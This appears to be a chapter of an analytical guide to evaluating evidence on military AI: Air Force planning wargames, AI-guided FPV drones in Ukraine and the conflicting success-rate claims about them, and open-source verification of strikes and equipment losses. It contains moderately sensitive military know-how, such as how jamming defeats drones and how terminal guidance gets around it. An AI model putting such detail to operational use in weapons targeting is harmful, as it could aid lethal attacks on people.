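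Officials gave very different figures for the same event. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the machines produced ten options in eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, which is a 120-fold difference in time. The two officials were probably measuring different things, but neither explained what.

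Claude also said that some of the options were not viable, such as one that proposed using a heat-seeking weapon in cloudy weather. Invalid options matter more as the total grows. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a crew would have 300 for each. If 70% were valid, the rate Ohlund gave for one company, 90 of the 300 would be bad, and the crew would depend on the software to rank the plans well.

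In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools produced complete courses of action, such as how to protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

Henley's account doesn't say how many people took part, how many plans the judges scored or who the judges were. Suppose they scored only 25 human plans and found 12 viable. Chance alone could then put the true human rate anywhere from about 30 to 67%, which is still far below 97%. The comparison itself is the bigger problem, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

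- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The crews used unclassified approximations of their usual data. Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, which people forgot under pressure and the software did not.
- The company with the 97% tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the briefing documents for its software.
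- Making these plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The experiment therefore supports the narrow but useful claim that software can beat people at unfamiliar planning problems when someone has prepared the data. It can't show how the software would perform with poor or false data, which an enemy would try to supply. It also left the weakness that Claude had described unresolved, because people added the effects of weather by hand.

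In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies into one workflow. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now do five or six in that time. Practice during that week may explain part of the gain, and Ohlund said that analysis was still under way. In the latest sprint, software measured both baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The Air Force designed the scenario and built the measuring software, and the official account gives no numbers for the result.

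None of the published DASH figures shows how often a tired crew accepts a bad plan. Psychologists can test that directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft in ten scenarios. Each gave an answer, saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the adviser and its stated confidence, and some of the advice was wrong. They can therefore measure how often AI advice causes people to abandon a correct answer.

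### Snow, false alarms and official testers

Published accuracy figures for military recognition software are rare. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed and that developers then improved it, but the study includes no percentages. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are nearly three years old, but the size of the drop is still a good reason to ask whether a test included weather, terrain and camouflage that the developers had not prepared for.

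The mix of objects in a test can matter as much as the weather. If software finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks, 99% of its alerts will be correct on a test range where half the vehicles are tanks. If the same software scanned 100,000 vehicles in a region where one in 1,000 was a tank, it would find 90 of the 100 tanks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve would be correct.

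The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and end its contractor support. The office had already become less open in early 2022, when it left some findings out of the public version of its annual report. A forecast that depends on official public test results for an AI system should therefore start from a lower probability than it would have five years ago.

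### Checking a trial result

1. **Comparison group.** Find out what the same people achieved on the same task without the software, and which they did first. If the only comparison is with an earlier war, the result supports a forecast that the system works, but not a forecast of how much it helps.
2. **Adapting opponent.** Ask whether the opposing side could study the system, change its behaviour and win.
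3. **Who chose the conditions.** If the system's owner chose the scenario, the data and the judges, discount favourable results and take unfavourable ones seriously.
4. **Unpublished failures.** Count the tools and trials, then the published results. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The best of the seven will score about 90% on average, by luck alone.
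5. **Task speed and combat result.** Work out how much of the whole process the faster step takes up. If planning takes 19 minutes of a three-hour process, cutting it to one minute makes the whole process 10% shorter.

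## Field reports on AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The figures on drones in Ukraine come from soldiers, manufacturers and officials, and from researchers who interviewed them, rather than from comparisons of matched groups like those in the Link 16 trials. Estimates of how often an FPV drone succeeds range from about 10% to 80%, and much of that variation exists because people count different things.

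### How an FPV attack runs

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes the process from the inside. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. An attack went roughly like this:

1. Headquarters asks the team to hit a target. The team declines if weather, faulty equipment or jamming rules out a hit.
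2. The team prepares a drone and waits for a free radio frequency, sometimes for half an hour, because up to a dozen teams may share a handful of them.
3. The pilot flies the drone for up to 10 kilometres. It has no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator gives directions aloud.
4. The pilot finds the target and crashes the drone into it, setting off up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive.

The pilot needs two radio signals throughout the flight, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. Jammers drown them out by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes Russian jamming in her March 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres,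 and use larger ones with generators to block much wider areas.

Hills and buildings also block the signal, and a drone close to the ground often loses it even without such obstacles. Pilots then make the drone climb, point it at the target and hope that momentum carries it there. The link is therefore least reliable during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it.

In Jajcay's team, 43% of flights ended with the drone hitting the right target and exploding. Russian jamming brought down 31%. In about 10%, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. Interference from other drones caused at least 3% of flights to fail, and Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about caused another 3%. If these causes don't overlap, missed targets, dead batteries and collisions with trees or power lines account for the remaining flights, roughly 10%.

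### What terminal guidance changes

Terminal guidance steers a drone only on the last stretch of its flight. Drone makers told CSIS that a system called VGI-9 was among the most widely used. The pilot flies to the target area and, if jamming starts on the way, can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. The pilot then finds the target on the screen and switches on the lock. The drone steers itself towards the selected point, though the pilot can still adjust its course while the signal lasts. A similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs $50 to $100. One of its algorithms follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

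If a jammer reaches 300 metres and the pilot locks the drone onto a target from 500 metres, the drone no longer needs its radio link to the pilot when jamming cuts it. At 100 kilometres an hour, it crosses the jammed zone in about 11 seconds. But the software steers towards the whole vehicle and cannot reliably pick out a weak spot on a tank, so it should increase the share of drones that hit their targets more than the share that destroy them.

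AI guidance also does nothing for a drone that won't take off or a warhead that won't explode. Jajcay's figures give a rough idea of the possible gain. About one in five of the team's drones that hit a target failed to explode. If guidance had saved every flight lost to Russian jamming, and the same share of those had failed to explode, the success rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%. Saving half of those flights would have raised it to about 56%.

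That second figure is also close to the software's break-even point. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency Brave1, put the cost of simple AI targeting at about $150 per drone. Jajcay's flights cost about $500 each, so the extra $150 lowers the cost per hit only if the success rate rises above 56%.

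In all the cases above, a person still chooses the target. But a few systems now meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by people but found its own target. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones* describes a Ukrainian interceptor that identifies, tracks and attacks enemy drones by itself.

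Software that chooses a target must identify objects, while terminal guidance only has to track a target that a person has already marked. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse AI targeting and that it can mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Smart weapons* that its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. This total combines navigation by landmarks, object recognition and terminal guidance. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision to attack. It says one recognition system detects 70% of the enemy equipment in its video feeds, but does not give a false alarm rate.

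### One unit, several success rates

Jajcay's 43% applies only to drones that took off. The rate falls to between 20 and 30% if it includes missions that headquarters requested and the team declined, which implies that the team declined between 40 and 115 requests for every 100 missions it flew. About a quarter of the drones also had faults that stopped them from taking off.

Suppose a unit without AI has these rates and receives 1,000 drones. It launches 750, of which 400 hit their targets and 320 explode. Suppose also that 80 of those destroy the target and that another drone clearly films 40 of the kills (these last two numbers are invented).

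| What counts as success | Per drone issued (1,000) | Per launch (750) | Per arrival (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explodes on target (320) | 32% | 43% | 80% |
| Destroys the target (80) | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Kill confirmed on video (40) | 4% | 5% | 10% |

A manufacturer and a critic could truthfully put this unit's success rate at 80% and 4%, respectively. Anyone who used the 11% as the "before" figure and the 80% as the "after" would find a sevenfold improvement in drones that had not changed.

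Published figures also change when they are cited. In the RUSI paper that credited small drones with 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. Most of those that hit armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, cites that paper but gives 60 to 80% as the share that fail to *destroy* their targets. By Watling and Reynolds's account, the share failing to destroy an armoured vehicle would be higher. If 70% don't reach their targets and more than half of the rest don't destroy the vehicle they hit, over 85% fail.

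The following figures all describe ordinary FPVs. The official in the fifth row spoke anonymously to Reuters in July 2024.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds | Drones that reach their target | 20–40% |
| Jajcay | Flights that hit and explode | 43% |
| Jajcay | The same, including declined requests | 20–30% |
| CSIS, from operators | Successful missions | 10–15%, or 30–50% for skilled pilots |
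| Ukrainian official | "Target strike rate" | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots |
| OSW | "Accuracy" in 2024 | 70% |

Jajcay's definition is the clearest, but the article doesn't give the number of flights. If there were 100, the team's true rate could be anywhere from about 33 to 53% given sampling error alone. The figure also comes from one team in one sector. Still, Jajcay counted the failures as well as the successes, and a drone pilot has little to gain from saying that drones disappoint.

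Hit counts can mislead too. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 soldiers. Even if both figures are right, that is about one casualty for every seven hits. The other hits may have been on vehicles, equipment, empty positions or targets that something else had already struck.

### Where the 70 to 80% figure comes from

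The best-known claim about AI in this war is that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. It comes from Bondar's study, which attributes the gain to "autonomous navigation", a term that includes terminal guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reported it as a "three- or four-fold" improvement. As support, Bondar writes that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies "agreed that these figures are correct". Bondar doesn't cite a trial, give a number of flights or define success.

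A very similar number had appeared earlier as a prediction. *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems* (Hunder, 2024), a Reuters report, cited an unnamed official who put most units' hit rate at 30 to 50% and expected AI-operated FPVs to reach about 80%. The Christian Science Monitor ran the story as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, with a subheading that credited the improvement to "early tests", but the story describes no tests. Five months later, Bondar's study presented the number as an established fact.

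Bondar's interviewees may have been repeating the prediction, or they and the official may all have known of unpublished trials. None of these accounts contains a measurement that supports the 70 to 80% figure.

The baseline is also shaky. A rise from 10–20% to 70–80% multiplies the success rate by a factor of 3.5 to 8, but if the official's 30–50% is the right baseline, the factor is only 1.4 to 2.7. Bondar also writes that units with AI navigation often need one or two drones per target where they once needed eight or nine. This may be the original claim restated rather than separate evidence, since one success in eight or nine attempts is a rate of 11 to 13%.

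The two figures may also count different things. If the 70 to 80% covers only attacks in which the pilot achieved a lock, it leaves out most of the usual failures, such as drones that never took off, crashed on the way or were jammed before the pilot could lock on.

It is hard to tell whether even those attacks succeeded, because the software is most useful when the pilot has lost the video. Suppose a crew makes 100 locked attacks, sees 45 hits and 15 misses, and loses the video in the other 40. Counting only the attacks it saw gives a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

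Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which sells guidance software, told Reuters that crews could not always confirm strikes where jamming was heavy. The company had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software by late 2024, and Vovchuk said drones using it had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many logistics targets. This is an unusually modest claim from a seller, though the three tanks are a minimum.

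### The 2026 test and the spread of AI guidance

Better evidence came in September 2026 from *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, in which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that it and Brave1 tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts.

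LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that Brave1 called its test the first on this scale under a single scenario, so the 2025 figures cannot have come from a comparable test.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds. If attempts are independent, a drone with a 50% hit rate has a 50% chance of passing. If all seven systems had a true hit rate of 60%, there would still be a nearly one in four chance that six or more passed. The results are therefore consistent with a hit rate of 70 or 80%, but they don't establish it. The ministry's description mentions no jamming, and no human pilots flew the same course for comparison.

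The test does show progress on a weakness soldiers had complained about. In the summer of 2025, a pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. Makarchuk said at the time that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. A forecaster who assumed the 2025 complaints still held in late 2026 would be too pessimistic, at least about what the best systems can do on a test range.

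The ministry also says successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gives no starting number. The increase could come from using ten times as many guided drones, with no change in hit rate. *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, also from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports flights of up to 25 kilometres under jamming. Officials said "certain solutions" had completed the full testing cycle, but not how many had not, and withheld technical details for security reasons.

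The best evidence on how many drones have such guidance is for 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. In 2026 the ministry counts more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones and 46 AI products on its online marketplace, and it wants every drone at the front to have AI and computer vision. None of these figures measures the share of drones that carry terminal guidance today. The tenfold rise suggests that the share is well above 0.5%, but the 100% goal may not be met, since Replicator fell short of its own target.

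Adoption has also fallen before. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest collapsed by June. He blamed another firm for selling cheap kits without training. He may be right, but he has a reason to blame a competitor.

AI guidance also competes with fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and carries a signal that can't be jammed. Russia used cable-guided drones on a large scale from early 2025, and OSW considers them one of the main reasons Ukraine lost its foothold in Russia's Kursk region. But the cable snags on obstacles, and ten kilometres of it roughly doubles the price of a drone, according to Jajcay. Watts found that forces adopt guidance early where they have no effective alternative. The availability of cable may therefore explain why AI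 guidance spread slowly even though jamming was a serious problem.

### Western drones

The X2 drone, made by the American company Skydio to Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications and range. Skydio told CSIS that the failure damaged its reputation in Ukraine. Its staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor, the X10D, and it has shipped about 1,000 drones there. The X2 failed because of its radio, so the episode provides little evidence about how well its software recognised objects. Skydio also had a commercial reason to be frank about the X2's failure, since it was selling the X10D.

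The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian forces had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, in 2024 after it crashed and missed targets.

Shield AI, another American firm, reported better results. According to the company, its V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew through the signals of seven jammers on a test range, then found a Russian air defence battery in contested territory for Ukrainian rockets to strike. Company engineers supported the flight on site, so the account shows that the drone can do this with expert help, but not how often an ordinary crew would succeed.

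### Who the witnesses are

Most of this evidence comes from one side of the war, and often from people that side chose or allowed researchers to meet. The French research institute Ifri (2026) drew on field interviews with soldiers, companies and officials in Ukraine and NATO countries. It thanks a Ukrainian colonel for comments on the draft, along with the armed forces' Military Innovation Center and Dignitas, an organisation that runs a Ukrainian drone project. The head of Dignitas, Lyuba Shipovich, also told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best against fixed targets 40 to 120 kilometres away. When two reports agree, it is worth checking whether they share sources.

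Researchers also spend more time with good units than with average ones. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* states that it describes a subset of units with "disproportionate success", not how most units operate. Such units are the right ones to study for new tactics, but their hit rates are likely to be too high for the army as a whole, just as skilled pilots' hit rates of 30 to 50% are well above the 10 to 15% that operators gave for most missions.

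One pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that the crew could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away, apparently a Russian tank, without AI guidance. The pilot is well placed to know that, but one successful strike doesn't show how often the guidance works, and crews may use the software on easier targets. Volkov said the software was most useful when a vehicle was already burning and clearly visible. In one operation near Kharkiv, Volkov's team switched it on only after the first hit. Jajcay likewise found that the vast majority of the team's flights were against targets that another weapon had already struck.

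Those repeat strikes matter more because Ukraine rewards units for them. Under a government bonus programme, units submit video of their strikes, and officials check it and award points. The units exchange the points for drones and other equipment. In 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

Units must submit video to earn points for a kill, which makes kills hard to invent. But two crews can film the same vehicle, and each has a reason to claim it. Units also have no reason to submit their misses, so points can help count kills, with some double counting, but cannot give a success rate. Published clips have a similar bias.

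Manufacturers also have an incentive to seek favourable field reports. The defence ministry directs about 80% of its resources to systems already proven effective in combat, according to Korabelov.info's *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare*. This is a sensible way to buy weapons in a war, but it means a company's next contract may depend on what soldiers report about its last batch.

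### Where the accounts agree

Witnesses with opposing interests agree on much about the effect of drones. Jajcay, who advised NATO countries not to invest in FPVs, still thought it broadly accurate that drones of all kinds cause 60 to 70% of casualties. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander, whose own weapon the drones threaten, said tanks won't enter an open field because FPVs would hit them. OSW reports that both armies have pulled tanks and artillery several kilometres back from the front line.

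Officials, pilots and researchers all treat jamming as a leading cause of drone failure, but they disagree about how often it is to blame. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones in 2024, while Jajcay's team lost 31% of its flights to it. CSIS and OSW both found that AI guidance software could not reliably hit a chosen weak point on a vehicle. No one in these accounts reports a lower success rate for AI-guided drones than for ordinary ones under heavy jamming, so AI guidance very likely helps in those conditions, though by an unknown amount.

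Sources agree less on how much drones explain Ukraine's better results in 2026. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the military analyst Rob Lee based the case for optimism on Ukraine regaining the advantage in drones. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributed some of the weakening of Russian pressure on Ukrainian positions to drones, but "much more of it" to better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery.

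## How open-source investigators verify battlefield events

Much of the evidence on drones in Ukraine comes from people with a stake in the conclusions. Open-source investigators instead use material that anyone can obtain, such as videos, satellite images, photographs of wreckage and public records, and they publish their methods so that others can repeat the analysis. Lewis and Postol did this in the 1990s, when they used television footage to measure how far Patriot missiles missed their targets. Phones and drones have since made much more of this material available.

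Bellingcat, an investigative group founded in 2014, works out where and when a video was filmed and which weapons it shows. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer network, puts geolocated footage from Ukraine and other wars on a public map. Oryx, a blog by military analysts, lists equipment losses, each supported by an image. Airwars collects and grades reports of civilians harmed in military operations.

The main written standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It divides the work into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. It was written with courts in mind, so its record-keeping standards are stricter than those most journalists follow.

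### One strike, step by step

Several teams published how they investigated the 28 February 2026 strike on the girls' school in Minab. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) is a reporter's account of the first two days.

The reporter first looked for the earliest upload of a video that showed a crowd outside a partly collapsed building. The reporter ran screenshots from several points in the video through the image searches of Google, Bing and Yandex, and found no copy from before 28 February. This test catches most old videos with new captions, but an old video can still pass if the search engines miss an earlier copy. Captions and embedded dates don't prove when a video was recorded either. Baydoun, in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools*, points out that people have usually screenshotted and forwarded a war photo many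 times before it reaches a viewer.

Investigators next preserve the material by saving the original file, its web address and the time they copied it. They also compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They need to work quickly because evidence can disappear. On 6 March, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing *The Economist*, a researcher found that satellite images of the Iranian coast viewed a day earlier were no longer available.

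Geolocation means working out where a camera stood, or what it filmed, from what the image shows. A source had told the New Lines reporter that the school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) on Resalat Boulevard. The reporter spent about 30 minutes following the boulevard on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking for the same large trees and building outline. Two other researchers, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, found the same coordinates. The reporter counted the three results as independent, but had seen somebody's match on Telegram before finishing, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than three fully independent results would be.

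Bellingcat had a harder problem in late March, when Iran's foreign ministry released two videos filmed from kilometres away. *Two Waves of Bombing* describes how Bellingcat used sightlines to locate the first camera. If a water tower appears directly in front of a building, the camera must be on the straight line through both. Another pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera is where the two lines cross. The first camera was probably at an electric substation just over 2.5 kilometres from the base.

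The video shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. The fourth hit the area around the school, about 200 metres behind a water tower. Bellingcat could not tell whether it hit the school or another damaged building about 100 metres away, because a single camera shows the direction of an explosion much better than its distance.

Chronolocation means working out when someone filmed a scene. Bellingcat compared the shadows in the videos with sun positions from SunCalc, a website that gives the sun's position for any place and time. In Minab at the end of February, the sun is due south shortly before noon. Shadows point west of north in the morning and east of north in the afternoon. Around midday they turn by about 25 degrees an hour, so an error of 10 degrees in reading a shadow would shift the estimated time by about 25 minutes.

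The first video was filmed at an estimated time between 10:30 and 11:30. The estimate was between 13:30 and 14:30 for a clip that Iranian media had released earlier in March, which shows one of the same impacts as the ministry's second video. Footage of the smouldering school had shadows like those in the first video, so the school was probably hit in the earlier of two waves of strikes. *The New York Times* found that social media users first reported strikes just after 11:30, which is consistent with that timing.

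Shadows alone cannot establish the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path in mid-October as in late February. Upload times, weather and satellite images from before and after an event can identify the day. Scenery also exposed a false claim about the school in Minab. Iranian monarchist accounts shared a photograph of what they said was a failed IRGC rocket that had hit it. The photograph showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab, and researcher Ali Noorani traced it to Zanjan, about 1,300 kilometres away.

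Identifying the weapon took longer. On 4 March NPR (2026) quoted an expert who thought an American strike more likely than an Israeli one, given the location and the type of munition. Four days later Iran's Mehr news agency circulated a three-second clip of a missile falling on a building near the school. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have in this war. The Associated Press (2026) independently worked out where the clip was filmed, but noted that nobody had published pictures of fragments.

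Iranian media later released pictures of fragments that they said came from the school. Bellingcat recognised parts of a Tomahawk missile, and *The New York Times* matched a contract number on one fragment to a contract for the missile. Bellingcat could not verify where the fragments were found.

Specialists identify weapons by comparing them with known examples, which can settle whether a particular weapon was used. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP) is a library of images for this purpose. OSMP had identified a new American missile, the PrSM, in a launch video that CENTCOM released on 1 March. BBC journalists cited that entry when they argued that the same type of missile had hit a residential area and sports hall in another Iranian town, Lamerd, on the first day of the war. If they are right, the strike was the missile's first confirmed use in a conflict.

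Investigators then look for independent images of the same event. The Mehr clip and the ministry's second video show the same impact from two places, which is much harder to fake than a single view. But both came through Iranian channels. The ministry's video contained added labels, pauses and a few frames out of order, and the ministry did not reply when Bellingcat asked whether a longer version of the first video existed. American satellite images were a more independent check. NPR was the first to report that images from the company Planet showed several buildings hit in what looked like a precision strike.

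The last step is to state how sure one is of each claim separately. Airwars does this with fixed grades, such as "fair", "weak" and "contested", for each report of civilian harm. A reasonable grading of the Minab evidence, as it stood in late March, would be this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The first video shows the Minab school | Trees, kerb and building match satellite images | Near certain |
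| Tomahawks hit the IRGC compound | Missiles visible in footage from two places | Near certain |
| The strikes came in two waves | Shadows, and explosions that do not match | Very likely |
| An American missile hit the school | Tomahawks next door, fragments of uncertain origin, reported US inquiry | Very likely |
| The fourth explosion hit the school itself | Direction only, with another damaged building nearby | Undecided |

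President Trump blamed Iran (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026). News organisations then reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States probably responsible. This finding is the strongest support for the open-source conclusion because it went against the military's own interest. Much remained unexplained, and in July the Associated Press published a report headlined "We still don't know the full story" (Frankel, 2026).

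### A launch site in the wrong place

Tracing rockets' paths back across a map can lead to a persuasive but wrong launch site. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. UN inspectors measured the directions two of the rockets had come from, and Human Rights Watch and *The New York Times* extended those lines on a map. The lines met at a Syrian Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres from where the rockets landed.

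That December the *Times* reported a study of the larger rocket by Richard Lloyd, a weapons specialist, and Postol, the physicist who had measured the Patriot's misses. They estimated that the rocket could fly only about three kilometres, so it could not have come from the base. The first analysis had lacked a reliable range for the larger rocket, and crossing flight paths alone could not locate the launch site, since any two lines that are not parallel meet somewhere. The correction changed the estimated launch site but did not, by itself, show who had fired.

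The same check applies to the Minab sightlines, which locate a camera, not a launcher. Bellingcat could test its answer by seeing whether everything else in the frame matched the view from the substation. A bearing from a crater can be tested in far fewer ways.

### Counting losses

Investigators can count equipment losses by verifying them one at a time. They call a loss visually confirmed only if an identifiable image of it exists. In late August 2026, *Attack On Europe* (Oryx, 2022) listed 24,035 Russian equipment losses. These included 4,440 tanks, of which 3,346 were destroyed, 165 damaged, 391 abandoned and 538 captured. Each entry links to its image, so readers can check it.

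Oryx's totals depend on its counting rules as much as on its pictures. It leaves out civilian vehicles, derelict equipment and anything whose original owner it cannot establish. If one army captures a vehicle and then loses it, Oryx counts only the first owner's loss. For aircraft (Oryx, 2022), it also accepts death notices for pilots and loss reports from a Telegram channel run by a Russian air force pilot, but it excludes videos of drone shootdowns because several might show the same drone. Its tank and aircraft totals therefore rest on different standards of proof.

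Such a list misses some losses, since nobody photographs every wreck. If *p* is the chance that an image of a loss reaches the list, the true number is roughly the count divided by *p*. With 1,000 confirmed losses, that is 1,250 if *p* is 0.8 and about 1,667 if *p* is 0.6. Duplicates and decoys inflate the count. Two photographs of one burnt-out tank, taken weeks apart, can be counted as two losses, and a good wooden gun can pass for a real one. Oryx says it makes every effort to avoid duplicates, and the count is a true minimum only as far as it succeeds.

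The hard part is estimating *p*. Researchers can do so by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one list has 400 losses, another has 300, and 120 appear on both. The second list caught 120 of the first list's 400, or 30%. If it catches 30% of everything, its 300 entries imply 1,000 losses in all:

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make a loss more likely to appear on the other. This is usually false for lists of war losses, because their compilers draw on the same Telegram channels. Suppose there were 1,000 losses but only 500 left any public footage. Lists of 400 and 300 picked at random from those 500 would share about 240 entries, and the formula would give 500, which is the number of filmed losses rather than the total. Failing to recognise the same vehicle on both lists makes the estimate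 too high. If 120 losses were on both lists but the compilers matched only 100 of them, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200.

### Oryx against the official claims

The official claims are far higher than Oryx's counts. *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of August 22, 2026* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives 12,292 tanks and 25,176 other armoured fighting vehicles. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed 31,455 Ukrainian tanks and other armoured vehicles by 30 October (Кузнецов, 2026, *В Минобороны назвали число дронов ВСУ, сбитых с начала СВО*). Oryx's list of Ukrainian losses had 6,082 such vehicles in late August, including 1,456 tanks.

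| Losses | Oryx, late August 2026 | Opponent's claim | Claim divided by Oryx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian tanks | 4,440 | 12,292 | 2.8 |
| Russian tanks and other armoured vehicles | 14,163 | 37,468 | 2.6 |
| Ukrainian tanks and other armoured vehicles | 6,082 | 31,455 | 5.2 |

The categories may not match exactly, and the Russian claim is two months later than Oryx's count, but neither problem could produce gaps this large. Ukraine's tank figure would be right only if Oryx had listed 36% of lost Russian tanks, and Russia's figure only if Oryx had listed about 19% of lost Ukrainian armour. If *p*, the share of lost Russian tanks that Oryx lists, is between 0.6 and 0.8, the true loss is between 5,550 and 7,400.

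Investigators can also test a claim with simple arithmetic. In June 2023, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) found that Russia had claimed to have destroyed 9,915 Ukrainian tanks and armoured vehicles, when Ukraine had only 8,165, including those its allies had supplied. Ukraine's figure for Russian tank losses passes the same test, though not by a wide margin. Common estimates gave Russia about 3,000 tanks in service and 10,000 in storage before the invasion. Russia has built more since, and a repaired tank can be lost again.

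Oryx recorded the loss of about 2.3 Russian armoured vehicles for every Ukrainian one. That is the true ratio only if images of both sides' losses are equally likely to reach its list. If that probability were 0.8 for Russian losses and 0.6 for Ukrainian ones, the true ratio would be about 1.7.

Exaggerated claims can still be useful for tracking change if the exaggeration stays constant. h.ua's *Сили оборони України знищили 1004 російські танки з початку 2026 року* (2026) reports that Ukraine's claimed total of destroyed Russian tanks had reached 12,492 on 23 November, with 1,004 of them since January. The claimed rate was more than three tanks a day until 22 August and about two a day afterwards. The drop may mean Russia is sending fewer tanks forward, and it is weak evidence about whether Ukrainian weapons have become more or less effective.

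### What strike videos leave out

Published clips, like the videos that Ukrainian units submit for points, leave out the misses, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Suppose one drone unit hits its target on 20 of 100 flights and another on 70 of 100. If each posts only its 15 best clips, viewers cannot tell from them which unit hits more often.

Captions can also mislead. The Scripps News report *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) describes a video that Russian military channels presented as the elimination of enemy forces in eastern Ukraine. Independent monitors realised that the FPV drone was attacking a young civilian. The footage was genuine and the drone hit its target, but anyone who counted it as a successful strike on a soldier would have been wrong.

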